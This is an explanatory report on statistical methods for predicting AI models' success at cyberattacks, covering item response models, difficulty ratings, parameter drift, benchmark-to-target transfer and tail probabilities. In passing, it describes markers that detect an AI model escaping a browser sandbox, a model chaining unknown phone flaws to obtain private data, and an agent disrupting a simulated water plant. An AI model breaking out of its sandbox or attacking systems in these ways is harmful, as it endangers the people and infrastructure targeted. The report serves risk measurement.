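Partial progress can provide some information about tasks that every AI model fails. Irregular places markers in its test systems to detect such progress. For example, an AI model that controls only a phone's browser should not be able to learn which other apps are installed, so the evaluators install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the AI model's reasoning, the AI model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never completes the attack. An item response model could treat such intermediate results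 as easier items, as long as it accounts for their order.

### Predicting the difficulty of a new task

An ordinary item response model has no information specific to an item until some AI model has tried it, so it can only assume that a new item resembles the others. If difficulties in a benchmark have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, an AI model of ability 0 could have anywhere from a 2% to a 98% chance of answering a new item correctly.

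One remedy is to predict difficulty from features of the item. The linear logistic test model, which the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, makes difficulty a weighted sum of features:

b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature, such as the number of reasoning steps, and the analyst estimates the weights w from items that AI models have already tried. The original version had no error term, but predictions need one because features never explain difficulty completely. If they explain 60% of the variance in the example, the standard deviation of what remains is 1.26. For a new item with a predicted difficulty of 0, the chance of success could still range from 8% to 92%. Good features therefore help more with predicting average success over many new tasks than success on a single one.

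The largest test of this idea for AI models uses ratings instead of simple counts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a task can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th feature is how hard the answer is to guess.

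GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The researchers ran 15 AI models on all the items. They defined an AI model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, they used only items that demand no more on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Each estimate depends only on that AI model's results and the ratings, so adding new AI models doesn't shift the scale.

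The researchers trained a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each AI model's results. They compared these forests with a fine-tuned language model that read the questions and with a random forest based on word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

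| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model in AUC on familiar tasks, but they carried over better to unfamiliar ones. This supports using them for new tasks, since the predictions used no other AI model's results on the items. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the work appeared in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for AI models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is close to the AUC of the predictions for those two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), but AUC is not the share of predictions that are correct. On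 new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 and 0.82.

The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which were also the strongest in the study. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 passed 84% of the items in the collection. The calibration error is an average over all items, so it reveals little about tasks that a model seldom passes.

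Extrapolating to harder tasks remains difficult even with good ratings. A random forest averages the results of similar items in its training data, so it treats a task more demanding than any of those items much like the hardest of them. The S-shaped curves used to estimate ability extend past level 5, but their shape there depends partly on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight in the fit. For an AI model that still often succeeds at level 5, this point helps determine where the curve falls to 50%.

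The researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10 and above. The levels would also need consistent spacing. *General Scales* used a rule of thumb for how much harder each level should be, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace this with estimates of how many people in the world could solve each item. The existing rubrics cover only text, so they leave out much of what an agent does in a long cyberattack.

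Irregular predicts the difficulty of open-ended attacks from more specific features, including the programming language, how thoroughly others have searched the code for flaws, the access the AI model starts with, and the number of weaknesses it will probably have to combine. The company then compares its predictions with the results. It judges an AI model's capability from the whole set of challenges, because the predicted difficulty of any single one may be wrong.

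### Older item parameters and newer AI models

Item difficulties estimated from older AI models may not apply to newer ones. Psychometricians call this item parameter drift. It is a failure of invariance between generations of AI models rather than between developers, and it can bias predictions even for tasks that have not changed.

Suppose every item in a test has difficulty 0 for older AI models. Developers then train a new model on a skill that half of the items require, which makes those items 2 units easier for it. If the new model has an ability of 0 in everything else, it passes 88% of that half and 50% of the rest, or 69% overall. A fit that uses the old difficulties estimates its ability at 0.8 and predicts a 23% chance of success on an unrelated task of difficulty 2, when the true chance is 12%.

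*RIDE* (2025) tested whether item difficulties are stable by adding five AI models to a group of 35 that had answered 2,000 mathematics questions. The order of difficulty hardly changed. This is weak evidence against drift, because the original 35 models supplied most of the data for both fits and the five added models were not a stronger generation. A better test would estimate difficulties separately from older and newer models and compare the estimates.

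Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closer to the real problem by predicting the scores of new AI models from those of older ones, although they use scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual items. Their method, BenchPress, works mainly on the log-odds scale. It describes each score by an overall level for the AI model, an overall level for the benchmark, and two further dimensions on which AI models and benchmarks can match. They tested it on 27 AI models, fitting it only to models released earlier. For each new AI model, they revealed a few randomly chosen scores and predicted the rest.

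| Scores revealed | Median error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 |

These errors are encouraging, but part of the improvement is automatic because the researchers count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If an AI model has 30 scores and they reveal ten, a third of the errors are zero, and only a quarter of the real predictions need to be within 2.6 points for the median error to be that low.

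Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their AI models better when they fitted to the middle third than when they fitted to the oldest third. Their predictions were also better when the data included another model with a similar pattern of scores, so a model that differs from all its predecessors is the hardest to predict.

Methods that predict a full benchmark score from a few items have the same difficulty. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods did much worse on AI models stronger than those used for fitting, and few then beat the average score on a random sample of items. The paper concludes that prediction fails "just when it is most needed: at the evaluation frontier". *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer,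 Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found a similar pattern when fitting methods to weaker AI models and testing them on the top 30%. A method based partly on item response theory lost less accuracy than most but still did worse than a random sample.

The exception in both studies was a method that corrects its own predictions. In its basic form, the analyst predicts the result on every item, runs a random sample of the items, and adds the average error on that sample to the average prediction. If the predictions average 60% over the whole benchmark and 58% over the sample, but the AI model passes 70% of the sample, the analyst adds 12 points and the corrected estimate is 72%. This works even if the item parameters are out of date, although Zhang and colleagues found only modest gains over a plain random sample. It can't help with a task that is too dangerous or expensive to run.

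An analyst may also want to predict the ability of an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Truong and colleagues found that ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If each tenfold increase in computation adds one unit of ability, a 5% chance of answering an item correctly would rise to about 13% with ten times the computation and 28% with a hundred times. The forecast assumes that developers keep the same training method and that the item's difficulty doesn't change. The researchers fit a separate line for each family of AI models, so a new family would need its own data.

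Findings about scaffolds may also carry over only partly to new models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) used an equation to predict how well different arrangements of cooperating agents perform. The study then tested five general findings on three new AI models, and the findings held in 11 of 15 checks. But the arrangement the equation predicted would be best was wrong for all three models. The models also performed differently as single agents, despite having the same score on a general capability index.

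In cybersecurity, a task's difficulty can change even if the AI models don't. Irregular notes that a challenge gets easier when someone publishes a technique for solving it, and harder when the software's makers improve its defences. Irregular therefore compares AI models only on the same version of its benchmark and at the same time.

### From a benchmark to a defended target

An AI model that succeeds on a benchmark might fail against a real organisation, because defenders can notice the attack and respond. But a human attacker can also correct the AI model's mistakes, supply stolen passwords or pick an easier target. On the log-odds scale, these effects add two terms to the Rasch model:

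log-odds of a successful attack = θ − b + h − d

Here h is the attacker's contribution and d is the effect of the defences that the benchmark left out. Suppose an AI model passes 60% of comparable test tasks and the attacker adds 1 unit. If the defences subtract 1 unit, the chance of success stays at 60%. It falls to 17% if they subtract 3 units and to 3% if they subtract 5. Running more benchmark tasks makes the estimate of θ − b more precise but does not help estimate h or d.

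Small changes to a task can alter its difficulty relative to other tasks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared difficulty estimates for the same questions in several languages. With the two-parameter model, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for mathematics problems and 0.47 for knowledge questions. Estimation error probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, difficulty estimates from a test network may transfer poorly to a company's network, because the two networks differ far more than a question and its translation.

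Some evaluators are making their tests more realistic. In Irregular's benchmark, AI models attack real phones, databases and network services that keep their normal protections, and nobody tells the models where the weaknesses are. The company distinguishes finding a flaw from carrying out an attack, because the target's use of the software may never run the flawed code, or an attacker may be unable to reach it. In one early test, an AI model combined several previously unknown flaws in a mobile device to obtain private information. This result is better evidence of danger than a solved puzzle, but the company's first report gives no success rates that a risk model could use. The challenges also don't yet require AI models to avoid triggering alarms, though Irregular lists this requirement as a possible extension.

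A small pilot suggests why that requirement matters. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four AI models on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Claude Haiku found the most weaknesses, 15 of the 21 on Ho's list, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks for normal operation while Haiku was working. A benchmark that counts only the weaknesses found would rank Haiku first. Ho wanted to know whether companies could safely use such agents to test their own systems, but the result also bears on attacks, since an intruder who wants to steal data quietly would gain little from an agent that disrupts the target. Ho ran each of the eight combinations of model and scenario only once, so the pilot can illustrate the difference between finding weaknesses and avoiding disruption but not measure it.

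Neither project measures how often criminals succeed with an AI model's help. Evaluators could get better evidence by running authorised attacks on defended networks, with human operators, and comparing the results with predictions from benchmarks. Suppose the real log-odds of success were on average 2 units lower than predicted, and this difference varied between targets with a standard deviation of 1.5. A predicted chance of 60% would then become about 17% for a typical target, and 95% of targets would fall between 1% and 79%. A risk model that used the original 60% would leave out this uncertainty.

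### Very small probabilities

Risk models sometimes need the probability of a rare event, such as a weak AI model completing a very hard attack. Evaluators seldom have enough attempts to observe such events, so they estimate the probability from the far end of a fitted curve, where the curve's shape is an assumption.

The logistic curve is the usual choice, but a probit curve, based on the normal distribution, is equally reasonable. We can stretch the probit curve so that both give exactly 10%, 50% and 90% at the same points:

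logistic: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), probit: P = Φ(x/1.7145)

Here x is ability minus difficulty, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At probabilities between 10% and 90%, the curves differ by at most about 1.1 percentage points, but they diverge quickly below 10%.

| Ability minus difficulty | Logistic | Probit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 28% | 1.0 |
| −2.2 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
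| −4 | 1.8% | 0.98% | 1.8 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.023% | 11 |
| −8 | 0.034% | 0.00015% | about 220 |

If attackers made 1,000 attempts a year at a task 6 units above the AI model's ability, the logistic curve would predict 2.5 successes a year, and the probit curve about one every four years.

It is hard to tell from ordinary results which curve is right. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points would take more than 6,000 attempts, even if the analyst knew the abilities and difficulties exactly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried both scales in their score-prediction method, and the median error was 7.8% of the true score with either one. A good fit in the middle of the range is therefore no evidence that a curve is right at the far end.

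Both curves may also be wrong. If an AI model has a 0.5% chance of succeeding by an unexpected route, such as an unchanged default password, its chance of success never falls below 0.5%, however hard the intended route is. Rare failures similarly limit how high the chance of success can go. Suppose a safeguard's ability to detect attacks is 6 units above their difficulty. The logistic curve implies that it misses about one attack in 400, and the probit curve about one in 4,300. If a software fault disables the safeguard 1% of the time, both figures are far too optimistic.

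The choice of curve matters somewhat less when ability is uncertain. If the gap of −6 has a standard deviation of 1, averaging over that uncertainty raises the logistic estimate to 0.40% and the probit estimate to 0.13%, so the ratio between them falls from 11 to about 3. An analyst can report both figures to show how much the estimate depends on the assumed curve. Direct testing would show which estimate is closer, but if an AI model never succeeds, an analyst needs about 3,000 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that its chance of success is below 0.1%.
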